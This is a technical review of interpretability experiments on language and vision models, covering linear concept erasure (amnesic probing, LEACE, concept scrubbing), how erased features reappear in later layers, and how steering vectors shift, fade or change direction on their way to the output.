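On the bracket task, the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions without erasing the feature. The models for this task have only 128 dimensions, and deleting 100 random directions from the transformer lowered performance by 0.59, so the drop of 0.93 from deleting the probe subspace is hard to interpret. The contrast was much clearer with 32 directions, where the drops were 0.83 for the probe subspace and 0.04 for random directions.

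These experiments have several limitations. Even the pretrained models are small by current standards. All the erasures targeted linear probes, and those in the pretrained models were mostly incomplete: only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within the limit of 256 directions. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. The random subspaces matched the probe subspaces in dimension but not necessarily in variance, so part of the loss could come from removing other information in the deleted directions.

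The basic design is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. It erases a linguistic feature from a model and measures how well the model still predicts words. The method includes the random control and a further check that gives the model back the correct labels for the feature. If the erasure removed only the intended feature, the labels should restore performance.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments on BERT, an early language model with 768-dimensional activations. BERT predicted 94.1 per cent of words correctly before the erasures, and the table gives the percentage afterwards.

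| Feature erased | Nullspace projection | Random, same number of directions | LEACE | Random, same number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In the first two rows, nullspace projection reduced accuracy less than random deletion did, so the drop is no evidence that BERT used the feature. It applied 779 and 765 projections, enough to remove almost everything in the activations. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues designed to alter activations as little as possible, removed at most one direction per class and reduced accuracy more than its random control every time. Giving the labels back restored accuracy to about 97 per cent after LEACE, but only to 87 per cent after nullspace projection had removed grammatical relations.

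### Checking that the probe and the intervention match

A refitted probe is useful only if it reads the tensor that the researcher changed, and Jiang found that standard software makes it easy to read the wrong one. A Mamba block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and the returned stream doesn't yet include that output. A researcher who saves only this stream gets it from one block too early. The resulting error was 31 per cent of the stream's length in the middle of the model and more than 90 per cent at either end. In the software for Pythia, the last entry in the list of layer activations is recorded after the final normalisation, but an intervention on the last block changes the stream before that normalisation. Jiang therefore left out one comparison at Pythia's last layer.

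Another problem arises when researchers standardise the activations before training a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation σ. To convert the probe back to the original coordinates, they must divide each weight by the σ of its coordinate. Suppose two coordinates have equal weights in the standardised probe, but one has a σ of 1 and the other 0.01. After the conversion, the second weight is 100 times the first, so the probe's direction points almost entirely along a coordinate that barely varies, and deleting that direction changes almost nothing.

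This seems to have happened in Mamba-130M on parity. The activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02 per cent, but deleting the whole subspace removed 89 per cent of the above-chance accuracy. Jiang advises disregarding a single-direction result unless the activations vary at least three times as much along that direction as along a random one, measured by variance.

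The choice of layer can also mislead. On the bracket task, probes scored 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer was an arbitrary choice among ties. In the four-layer Mamba, deleting the probe's direction at one tied layer lowered performance by 0.12 to 0.14, while deleting it at the other did not lower it.

### Why one layer is not enough

For a feature with two values, the LEACE formula reduces to

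r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix, and δ is again the difference between the two class averages. The fraction estimates how strongly the feature is present in x, and the formula subtracts that amount along δ. Between the two class averages, the fraction differs by exactly 1, so the subtraction removes the whole difference. Every linear probe at that layer then fails, including refitted ones.

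The guarantee covers only linear probes at the erased layer. The next layer combines tokens and applies nonlinear functions, and either operation can make the feature readable again. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues observed this in a 12-block transformer that analyses images and brightness measurements of galaxies (*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, 2026). They used LEACE to erase a galaxy's spatial extent from the first block's output. A refitted probe's R² (the share of variance it predicts) fell from 0.903 to 0. After the second block's attention, it rose to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unaltered model.

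The second block may not have recomputed spatial extent from scratch. The feature could have survived in differences between individual tokens, which the first probe would have missed because it read an average over all tokens, or in nonlinear form. The restored version also didn't fully replace the original. At the end of the model, a probe for the galaxy's redshift, which the researchers wanted to predict, lost 0.054 of R², compared with 0.011 when they fitted the eraser to shuffled labels.

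Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed concept scrubbing, which erases a feature at every layer:

1. Run a large sample of labelled text up to the first layer and collect the activations.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser on these activations and apply it to them.
3. Pass the erased activations through the layer to obtain the inputs to the next one.
4. Fit a new eraser on those inputs, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

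Fitting every eraser on the unaltered model would be simpler, but it can fail because each erasure changes what later layers receive. Suppose two classes differ by (1, 0) at layer 1. Layer 2 keeps this difference and adds a difference of 2 in the second coordinate, 1 from the first coordinate and 1 from neighbouring words. The classes then differ by (1, 2) after layer 2. If a researcher erases the feature at layer 1, only the part from neighbouring words remains, a difference of (0, 1). An eraser fitted on the unaltered model would remove the direction (1, 2), assuming the activations otherwise vary equally in every direction, and leave a difference of (−0.4, 0.2), which a refitted probe could detect. An eraser fitted on the layer 2 activations after the layer 1 erasure would remove (0, 1) entirely.

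Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven LLaMA and Pythia models. The loss of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69. The loss of Pythia-12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from guessing by word frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use word frequencies, so scrubbing probably did other damage too. An older erasure method, applied in the same way, raised the loss even more in every model.

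The same researchers also erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time. The effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11, which they took as a sign that the feature matters mainly there. But the effect would also be mild if the layers after an early erasure rebuilt part of speech from neighbouring words. The researchers could have tested this by refitting probes at those layers.

One later paper, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), scrubbed grammatical features from translation and parsing models, then probed the final encoder layer to confirm that they were gone. Word-for-word translation, which needs no grammar, got only slightly worse, so the scrubbing seems to have spared most other information.

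### Mapping where the feature returns

A full version of this check erases the feature at one layer L, fits a new probe at L and at each later layer T, and repeats the process for every L. The results form a matrix with entries

R(L, T) = (a′ − c) / (a − c)

where a′ is the refitted probe's accuracy at T after the erasure, a is the accuracy of a probe trained at T in the unaltered model, and c is chance. An entry of 0 means that the feature is unreadable at T, and 1 means full recovery. If entries on the diagonal, where T = L, are well above 0, copies remained. If a row starts at 0 and jumps to 0.9 at one layer, something between that layer and the one before it made the feature readable again. With R² in place of accuracy, the measurements on the galaxy model give entries of 0 and then 0.997.

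Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, produced a similar matrix for depth (how far away each part of the scene is) in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to classify images. Sanghavi took 20 pairs of images and, at one layer, replaced the component along the depth probe's direction with its value from the other image, rather than erasing it. The matrix records how far the depth probes' readings at later layers moved towards those for the other image, as a fraction of the movement at the layer of the swap.

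| Layer of the swap | Next layer | Two layers later | Four layers later | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 0.48 | – | – | 0.48 |

The effect of 0.12 after a swap at layer 1 could come from overwriting or from a change in depth's direction between layers 1 and 2. Sanghavi concludes that each layer partly re-derives depth from the rest of the activation and overwrites the swapped value, since otherwise the effect would stay near 1. But 1 is the wrong baseline, because each layer's probe has its own direction. Under the frozen prediction, a swap that changes the stream by s along ŵ_L changes the probe's output at T by only s(w_T·ŵ_L), which is small if depth lies along a different direction there. Comparing each entry with this prediction would separate the two explanations.

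Sanghavi also removed the depth direction altogether, which raised the probe's error by 49 to 165 per cent, and concluded that depth is concentrated in that direction. But that error came from the original probe, so it is weak evidence about whether depth survived elsewhere. A probe refitted after the removal might have recovered depth, as one did in Jiang's models.

### Finding what rebuilds the feature

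Once the matrix shows where a feature returns, researchers can look for the component that rebuilds it, as they do after an ablation. They freeze the output of one later attention head or MLP at a time, then refit the probe. If the refitted probe recovers less of the feature, that component helped rebuild it.

The value at which a component's output is frozen determines what the test can find. Suppose an erasure reduces the difference between two classes to 0. A later attention layer then adds 1.5, as it does in the unaltered model, and an MLP adds 0.5 only because of the erasure, so the restored difference is 2. Freezing the MLP at its output from the unaltered run lowers this to 1.5, because the MLP can no longer respond to the erasure. Freezing the attention layer at its unaltered output changes nothing, because that output already contains the feature. Detecting the attention layer's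 contribution requires replacing its output with the average over all inputs, which lowers the difference to 0.5. Freezing at the unaltered output therefore finds components that compensate for the erasure, while freezing at the average also finds those that write the feature with or without the erasure.

Freezing components one at a time can miss a group whose members can substitute for one another, so it helps to also freeze several together. Zhang and colleagues did this when they traced the effect of one attention head in the first block of the galaxy model. Ablating the head lowered the R² of the redshift predictions by 0.108 for the dustiest fifth of galaxies. They then ablated the head again while holding four influential later heads at their unaltered outputs. If the effect had passed through those heads, freezing them should have removed most of it, but it removed only 3 per cent,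 about as much as freezing four control heads. They froze only attention heads, so MLPs or many weak connections may have carried the rest.

### Features that survive in nonlinear form

Two classes can have the same average activation and still be distributed differently. Suppose the activations of one class are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and those of the other are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often. Both averages are (0, 0), so every linear probe fails and LEACE has nothing to remove. But the sum of the coordinates is always 2 or −2 in the first class and 0 in the second. An MLP can compute the absolute value of that sum with two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, which makes the feature linearly readable in the next layer. On a recovery matrix, this would look like recomputation.

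Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found something similar in DINOv2, a vision model. They trained it to classify birds in photographs while LEACE erased information about the background at layer 9. They measured how well probes detected the background on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At layer 9, the original probe scored 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, but a refitted nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. Because the eraser was in place during training, the model may have learned to rely on nonlinear forms more than it would have if the erasure had been applied only after training.

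A feature can also survive erasure in fixed text embeddings, where the model can't train around the eraser. In an experiment in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a nonlinear classifier identified the target feature with 88.0 per cent accuracy before LEACE and 84.5 per cent after it, where guessing gives 50. Two nonlinear erasers reduced the classifier's accuracy to 53.7 per cent, while accuracy on the main task fell from 75.8 to 73.9 per cent. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) introduces another method, which removes nonlinear dependence in repeated steps without changing the model's weights. But *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that existing nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

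A stronger eraser can add information. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) applied a quadratic version of LEACE to training data and then trained networks on the result. The networks learned more slowly at first, but after about 16 epochs (passes through the data), some had learned to use higher-order information that the eraser had introduced. Their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited data.

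Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a feature from every nonlinear probe while preserving the rest of the activation, unless researchers know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activation could contain the feature in encrypted form. A sufficiently powerful probe could also compute the feature from other information, as a later layer might. Whether a feature counts as surviving in nonlinear form or as recomputed therefore depends on how much computation the probe is allowed.

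Linear erasure can succeed without changing the model's behaviour, and this result is also hard to interpret because the feature may survive in a nonlinear form. In one of Jiang's four-layer Mamba runs on parity, deleting 23 directions reduced a refitted linear probe's score to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, yet the model still solved the task. The model may have used a nonlinear form of the feature at that layer, or it may never have used the linearly readable form.

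## What happens to an added steering vector on its way to the output?

Steering adds information to the residual stream, unlike erasure, which removes it. Researchers can follow an added vector through the later layers by measuring the shift it causes there. There are several ways to measure this shift, and each can mislead.

### Four measures of the shift

Suppose a researcher adds αd to the residual stream at an earlier layer, where d has length 1. Let h be the stream at a later layer without steering and h′ the stream there with steering, so the shift is Δ = h′ − h. Let s be the vector the researcher would use to steer at the later layer.

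| Measure | Formula | Value if later layers don't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | ‖Δ‖ | stays at α |
| Projection on the added vector | Δ·d | stays at α |
| Cosine with the later layer's own vector | Δ·s / (‖Δ‖‖s‖) | the cosine between d and s |
| Cosine between the two streams | h·h′ / (‖h‖‖h′‖) | rises if the stream grows |

The projection is the most direct test of whether later layers oppose the vector. Because layers only add to the stream, the projection at the steered tokens is α plus the total change in what the layers in between write along d. If it falls, those layers wrote less along d than they did without steering, but they weren't necessarily correcting for the vector. For example, a layer might normally write 3 units of politeness, but only 1 when the stream is already polite. The projection then falls by 2, even though the layer adds politeness in both runs.

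The shift can also grow while its projection onto d falls. If α is 4, and later layers remove 2 units along d and add 5 perpendicular to it, the projection drops to 2 but the size rises to √(2² + 5²) = 5.4. Someone who measured only one of the two would see either amplification or the loss of half the effect.

Adding a steering vector at an early layer changes the activations at later layers. The cosine between that change and a later layer's own steering vector shows whether the early vector has turned into the one a researcher would have used there. Steering can still work when the cosine is low, because different directions can produce the same behaviour.

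The cosine between the steered and unsteered streams is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose the unsteered stream is 100 units long and a researcher adds 20 units at right angles to it. The cosine is 0.981. If later layers then lengthen the unsteered stream to 400 units by adding the same content in both runs, the cosine rises to 0.999. Its distance from 1 has shrunk by a factor of about 15, even though the shift is still 20 units long and no layer has responded to it.

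### Does the stream recover?

*Detecting the Disturbance* tested vectors for ten concepts, such as "dust" and "betrayal", in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model. After the addition, the cosine between the streams rose back towards 1 and the projection decayed roughly exponentially. The researchers concluded that the model actively weakens the vector, and that this helps explain why vectors added at late layers had little useful effect.

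Growth of the residual stream could explain the rising cosine but not the falling projection. If the fall is exponential, each layer removes about the same share of what remains, but the paper only plots the decay and gives no rate.

However, recovery poorly explains why late vectors fail. A vector added at layer 20 passes through fewer layers that could remove it than one added at layer 2, yet the early vectors worked best. In one test, the researchers added a vector to the tokens of one sentence out of ten and asked the model which sentence contained an injected "thought". With a vector of strength 5 at layer 2, the model chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With vectors added at layers 11 to 20, it did no better than guessing.

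The researchers' other explanation fits this better. The vector changes the tokens of one sentence, and attention has to carry its effect to the token where the model answers. In a version with five sentences, the researchers added the vector at layer 2 and measured how much attention the final token gave to each sentence. In all 32 heads of layer 3, the altered sentence always gained the most attention. The researchers also read off an answer after each layer by applying the final normalisation and unembedding. This answer was correct in 28 per cent of cases at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

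The answer therefore improved across the same layers in which, according to the researchers, the vector was fading. The most natural explanation is that attention had copied information about the vector into different directions at another token, so projecting onto the original vector wouldn't detect it.

### An unexpected push towards "yes"

The same vectors also made the model more inclined to say it had detected an injected thought, a side effect that nothing about dust or betrayal would have predicted. The researchers asked the model whether it had detected such a thought in a particular sentence. Without steering, it preferred "no" to "yes" by 3.96 logits. Adding a vector of strength 5 to that sentence at layer 0 narrowed the gap by 3.19 logits. The model still preferred "no" by about 0.8 logits on average, but the researchers scored each answer relative to the unsteered preference,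 so the model seemed to detect the vector with 97.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

As a control, the same vectors were added while the model was asked unrelated questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The gap narrowed by 3.22 logits. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the changes on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of −0.01 logits. The apparent detection was therefore a general change in how the model answers yes-or-no questions. The small difference is stronger evidence for this than the correlation, because two effects can correlate almost perfectly even if one is twice as large as the other.

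The frozen prediction for this effect is exactly zero because the vector changed only the sentence's tokens and the model answered at a later token. The entire 3.19-logit change therefore came from the response of later layers. The change was also largest for vectors added at layer 0, where the most layers remained for recovery.

The vectors pushed the answers towards "yes" only when added at early layers. Averaged over strengths, the push was 1.65 logits at layer 0 and 0.49 at layer 4, but from layer 8 onward the answers moved slightly towards "no", by 0.13 to 0.42 logits. That movement was almost the same for vectors added at layers 16 and 30. A vector added at layer 30 has hardly any layers left in which to affect the answer, so part of the movement may come from an error in the unsteered baseline. Answers to the control question moved in the same direction as answers to the detection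 question, whether towards "yes" or "no".

### Shifts that turn but still work

A vector can also lose its original direction and remain effective. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's answers to mathematics problems. They trained a separate vector for each layer and added one at a time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 28-layer model, averaged 14.3 per cent accuracy on six benchmarks without steering and 43.8 per cent after they fine-tuned the whole model. A single vector at layer 0 raised accuracy to 35.1 per cent, and one at layer 16 raised it to 40.1 per cent.

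Vectors at many layers worked about equally well, but the shift from an early vector probably works by a different route from the later layer's own vector. The shift from the layer 0 vector had a cosine of 0.31 with the vector trained for layer 1, 0.14 with the one for layer 7 and 0.03 with the one for layer 20, which suggests that an early vector doesn't turn into the later layer's vector on the way. To check that direction mattered, Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be at right angles to the originals, and neither worked as well as the original.

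The shift also came to differ from token to token. If later layers didn't respond, every token would have the same shift, and its cosine with the average shift would be 1. For the vector added at layer 0, this cosine averaged 0.96 after one layer, fell to 0.31 by layer 25, and rose to 0.57 at the last layer. If the shifts have similar lengths, no fixed direction has a higher average cosine with them than the average shift does, so the originally added vector's average cosine with them was at most about 0.31 at layer 25. The projection onto the added vector may still have held steady, if that vector persisted while other changes accumulated.

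Steering vectors added at different layers before the last produced similar shifts at the last layer, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between the average shifts from any two layers. This similarity is a better explanation for the similar accuracies than the added direction persisting through later layers. The vector trained for the last layer was the exception, with cosine similarities of around 0.21 to the others. It mostly made the model begin its answer with "To", and adding "To" to the end of the prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's benefit.

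In one case, later layers clearly increased a vector's benefit. A vector trained for the next-to-last layer raised accuracy to 36.9 per cent. When Sinii and colleagues added the same vector after the last layer instead, so that only the final normalisation and unembedding could act on it, accuracy fell to about the 29.4 per cent reached by the last layer's own vector. Letting the vector pass through the last layer's MLP but not its attention preserved more than half of the benefit. The last layer converts this vector into a more useful change, so the frozen prediction would have underestimated its benefit.

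These vectors have an advantage over most steering vectors because they were trained for their effect on the final answer, after all the later layers have responded. Subtracting the average activations for two sets of texts produces a vector without accounting for that response. The experiments show that a shift can change direction sharply and still work, but they don't show that an ordinary steering vector usually will.

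### Rotating content that is already present

A recovery experiment can also change the direction of content already in the activations. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In each, Guda set aside the direction of the predicted token and, among the remaining directions, found the roughly four along which activations differed most between prompts. About an eighth of the way through the model, Guda randomly rotated the part of the activation that lay in these directions, without changing its length.

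On a set of tightly constrained questions, the rotation turned the content by an average of 102 degrees. The table gives the angle that remained at the next-to-last layer on those questions and on a varied set that included stories, code and several languages. The seven dense models use all their weights for every token. The other three are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks.

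| Model | Constrained questions | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven dense models | 0.19–1.72° | 0.30–1.58° |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.76° | 3.24° |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 4.30° | 4.77° |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.70° | 29.98° |

Guda interprets this as repair by later layers, with weaker repair in mixture-of-experts models. The evidence for that difference is limited. It comes from three models in two families, and on the constrained questions GPT-OSS 20B was barely outside the range of the dense models.

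Like the cosine between streams, an angle can shrink just because later layers add the same content in both runs. Suppose the content is 10 units long. Turning it by 102 degrees moves it by 15.5 units. If later layers add the same content in both runs until the part in these directions is 500 units long, the angle falls to about 1.8 degrees, but the 15.5-unit shift remains. Fifty-fold growth could therefore account for the largest angle in the dense models without any repair. The smallest angle, 0.19 degrees, would need growth of about 470-fold, so growth is less likely to be the whole explanation there. Measuring the size of the shift at each layer would show how much was repaired.

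The last layer gives another reason for caution, because in Mistral 7B the angle was 0.59 degrees at the next-to-last layer but 39.48 degrees at the last. Guda leaves out the last layer, arguing that the step to the output enlarges all disturbances uniformly, but enlarging everything by the same factor doesn't change an angle. The last layer may instead have removed much of the content the two runs shared, which would make a surviving shift visible again.

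What survived of the rotation had little effect on the next token, changing the model's predicted probabilities by only 0.052 nats on average (nats here measure the difference between two probability distributions). When Guda instead applied a rotation at every generated token, about 70 per cent of the way through the model, 64 per cent of the altered outputs differed from the unaltered ones starting at the first new token. Guda takes this as a sign that repair hides the importance of these directions when the rotation is applied only once. But the second experiment also used a later layer, other prompts and more directions, so it can't isolate the contribution of repair.

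A cleaner comparison in the same study varied only the depth of the intervention. Guda scrambled nearly all the other directions in the stream once, at either about 12 per cent or about 70 per cent of the model's depth. The first new token changed on 64.8 per cent of prompts after the early scramble and 83.3 per cent after the late one, which fits the idea that early changes leave more room for recovery. But fewer outputs stayed completely unchanged after the early scramble (6.1 per cent) than after the late one (9.6 per cent), so the early scramble wasn't less disruptive on both measures.

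### How normalisation weakens a vector

A steering vector can lose influence even if the residual stream's projection onto it stays constant. Before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding, Llama and Qwen models rescale a copy of the stream to a fixed length, then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. If the stream has grown longer, the rescaling shrinks the vector's contribution to that copy. The projection doesn't measure this loss because it is computed on the stream itself, which still holds the full vector.

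Suppose the stream is 100 units long, the added vector is at right angles to it, and the copy the layer reads is scaled to length 1, leaving aside the learned factors. An added vector of 10 units then has a component of about 0.10 in the copy. If the stream grows to 400 units, that component falls to 0.025. Researchers can compensate with a stronger vector, but only up to a point. In the 100-unit stream, a vector of 100 units has a component of 0.71, and one of 1,000 units has a component of 0.995. With the 1,000-unit vector, the component of the original content falls from nearly 1 to 0.10, so the layer reads little except the steering vector.

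If the steering vector points in the same direction as the stream, normalisation cancels it completely, because adding it changes only the stream's length. Normalisation's learned scale factors can also shrink the coordinates in which the vector is largest. After an ablation, normalisation tends to restore the logits because the stream has become shorter, but a steering vector usually makes the stream longer.

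Sinii and colleagues concluded that the normalisation at the entrance to layer 25 of the Qwen model limits a steering vector's effect, and their results seem to support this. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only 20.9 and 21.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 35.5 per cent at layer 22 and 38.2 per cent at layer 25. They trained further vectors at intermediate points, and accuracy largely recovered once they added the vector after that normalisation.

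Division by the stream's length can't be the full explanation, since training could have produced a longer vector. A copy of the last layer's vector, added at layer 24, would have matched the original's 29.4 per cent if it had passed through the later layers unchanged. Either the later layers made such a vector less useful, or training failed to find it.

### Are there stable regions?

Recovery might also come from a stable region, a part of activation space where moving the activation barely changes what later layers compute. The shift caused by the vector then shrinks to almost nothing downstream, until the vector is strong enough to push the activation out of the region and its effect appears abruptly. A layer that cancels half of any deviation would instead remove the same share at every strength, so measuring the shift at several strengths can distinguish these explanations.

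The Llama experiments contain only weak hints of a threshold. For vectors added at layer 4, apparent detection rose slowly and then faster, from about 50 per cent at strength 1 to 55 per cent at strength 3 and 70 per cent at strength 5. But the detection rate counts answers that crossed a cut-off, and that count can curve upward even if the logits change in proportion to the strength. In another test, the researchers added vectors of different strengths to two sentences and asked the model which was stronger. At layer 3, the model was right 83 per cent of the time for strengths 3 and 7, but 73 per cent for strengths 2 and 6. If the response were proportional at all strengths, the two pairs should have been about equally easy, because the strengths differ by 4 in both.

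The noise experiments by Jing and colleagues, however, are some evidence against stable regions. A stable region should absorb the smallest changes most completely, but at middle and late layers only the larger noise shrank. These results don't rule out stable regions, because random noise may behave differently from a steering vector, and growth relative to the residual stream isn't the same as an effect on the output.

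### Does steering at several layers stop the recovery?

If later layers weaken a vector, an obvious remedy is to add it again at several layers. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) claim in *CircuitSteer* that this prevents the stream from returning to its unsteered path. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, each with its own direction. They select features that are active together and point in similar directions at successive steering sites, then average their directions into one vector per site.

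They also report a simpler comparison that is more directly relevant to the claim. They applied a standard steering vector, the average difference between activations on texts with and without a behaviour, at one layer or at several. The table shows how much each version reduced the unwanted behaviour (larger is better) in the five cases where both had a measurable effect and kept the text acceptably fluent.

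| Model and behaviour | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxic continuations of web text | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| Gemma-2-2B, anger | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxic continuations of web text | 0.090 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxic comments | 0.034 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, anger | 0.023 | 0.038 |

Steering at several layers did better in four of the five cases, but Saadatinia and colleagues tested only 100 prompts per dataset, so the smaller differences may be noise. Neither version met the standard in the other three cases.

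Steering at more sites can produce a larger effect without stopping the recovery. Suppose the layers after each steering site always remove half of the shift. A vector of 4 units added only at the first of four sites shrinks to 2, 1, 0.5 and finally 0.25. If a researcher adds 4 units at every site, the shift after each stretch of layers is 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. The final shift is 15 times as large, but the layers still removed half of it every time. To show that the recovery was prevented, the researcher would have to show that the layers removed a smaller share of the shift.

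Vectors added at different layers may not reinforce one another. In the Qwen model, the shift from the layer 6 vector had a cosine of only 0.19 with the vector trained for layer 12 by the time it reached that layer. Steering at both layers could therefore combine two different changes instead of reinforcing one. Saadatinia and colleagues select for vectors with similar directions to avoid this problem, but the shift from the first vector may still change direction before it reaches the second site.

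Sinii and colleagues provide some evidence that steering at one layer can be enough. When the model sampled from its predicted probabilities, accuracy was 42.9 per cent with vectors at every layer and 40.1 per cent with the best single vector. When it always chose the most probable token, accuracy was 42.6 per cent with vectors at every layer and 43.9 per cent with a single vector at layer 15. Recovery in later layers therefore didn't stop one vector from working about as well as vectors at every layer. But training may have adapted that vector to how later layers respond, so steering at several layers could still help more when the vectors are simple differences in activations.

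## Does behaviour change in step with the representation?

Sinii and colleagues found that a steering vector can lose its direction in later layers and still improve a model's answers. A researcher who measures only the representation or only the behaviour can therefore misjudge an intervention. Measuring both gives four possible results.

| | Behaviour changed | Behaviour didn't change |
|---|---|---|
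| **Representation changed** | The model may use the representation, or the intervention may have opened an unusual pathway | Later layers may ignore or cancel the change, or the behavioural measure may be too coarse |
| **Representation didn't change** | The behaviour depends on something the probe doesn't read | The intervention was too weak, or it missed its target |

Researchers should measure the representation at a layer after the intervention. Adding αd raises the projection on d at the intervention site by α on every prompt, so a probe there can register a change even if no later layer uses it.

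### A readable feature with no control over behaviour

People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a drop in the price of a share they still own, than after a realised loss, where they have sold the share. Economists call this the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether Gemma 3 4B represents the difference between paper and realised outcomes, and whether that representation affects how much it bets. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, they subtracted the average layer 18 activation for paper outcomes from the average for realised ones. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of prompt in held-out sets, though less clearly on prompts that asked for a bet.

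They then added this direction at the last token of 648 casino and investment prompts. Each prompt asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level of 1 to 5. A positive strength pushes towards "realised" and a negative one towards "paper".

| Strength | Mean change in wager | Mean change in risk level | Median change in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 | 0 |
| 50 | +7.24 | +0.013 | 0 |
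| 75 | +8.21 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 100 | +15.24 | −0.050 | 0 |
| 150 | +12.80 | −0.080 | 0 |

The average wager rose whichever way the model was steered, so the rise is probably unrelated to realised outcomes. Each row covers only 473 to 483 of the 648 prompts, because many answers didn't contain usable numbers and steering sometimes broke the answer format.

In a further test, Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to label each scenario "realised" or "paper". It chose "realised" 14.0 per cent of the time without steering, 19.8 per cent at a steering strength of 100 and 12.0 per cent at −100. Its unsteered accuracy was 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. This test is weak evidence, since some prompts repeated the instructions and the direction came from a larger set of pairs. But it suggests Gemma hardly used the distinction even when asked about it directly, so the failure to change the wagers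 may not be specific to risk. Measuring the downstream shift would help show whether later layers cancelled the added vector or didn't use it.

### Does the best layer for reading also steer best?

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe reads the feature most accurately. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions at each layer, then added emotion directions at one layer at a time. A separate classifier scored the emotion in the generated text. For Qwen2.5-Omni alone, this took 16,800 generations. The table counts layers from 0.

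| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count a result as a dissociation if the best layers for probing and steering were at least five apart, or if the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect was below 0.30. All three models met the first criterion, but none met the second. Layers with more accurate probes therefore still tended to be somewhat better for steering.

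They also report a 26-fold difference in steering effect in Qwen2.5-Omni, but it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Adding a joy vector at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.55, compared with 0.02 at layer 27, where a random vector had an equal effect. Adding it at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15 (confidence interval from just below zero to 0.31), about seven times the effect at layer 27.

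The gap in Qwen2.5-Omni is also less striking than the layer numbers suggest. The probe peaked at layer 27 and steering worked best at layer 20, but the probe had already reached 95 per cent of its peak accuracy by layer 20, so choosing the earliest layer near the peak would have found the best layer for steering. Layer 27 is also the last layer, where a vector can affect the output only through the final normalisation and unembedding. In MiniCPM-o, steering towards joy at four layers raised its probability by only 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the choice of best steering layer may mostly reflect noise. Phi-4 is the most convincing case, because the peaks were ten layers apart and the same steering raised the probability of joy by 0.42.

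### A better predictor than a trained probe

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, replaced the trained probe with the model's own output step. The measure, called linear accessibility, applies the final normalisation and unembedding matrix W to the residual stream at layer ℓ, and counts how often the correct answer tᵢ ranks first among all tokens v:

A(ℓ) = share of prompts i for which argmaxᵥ [W · norm(hᵢ at layer ℓ)]ᵥ = tᵢ

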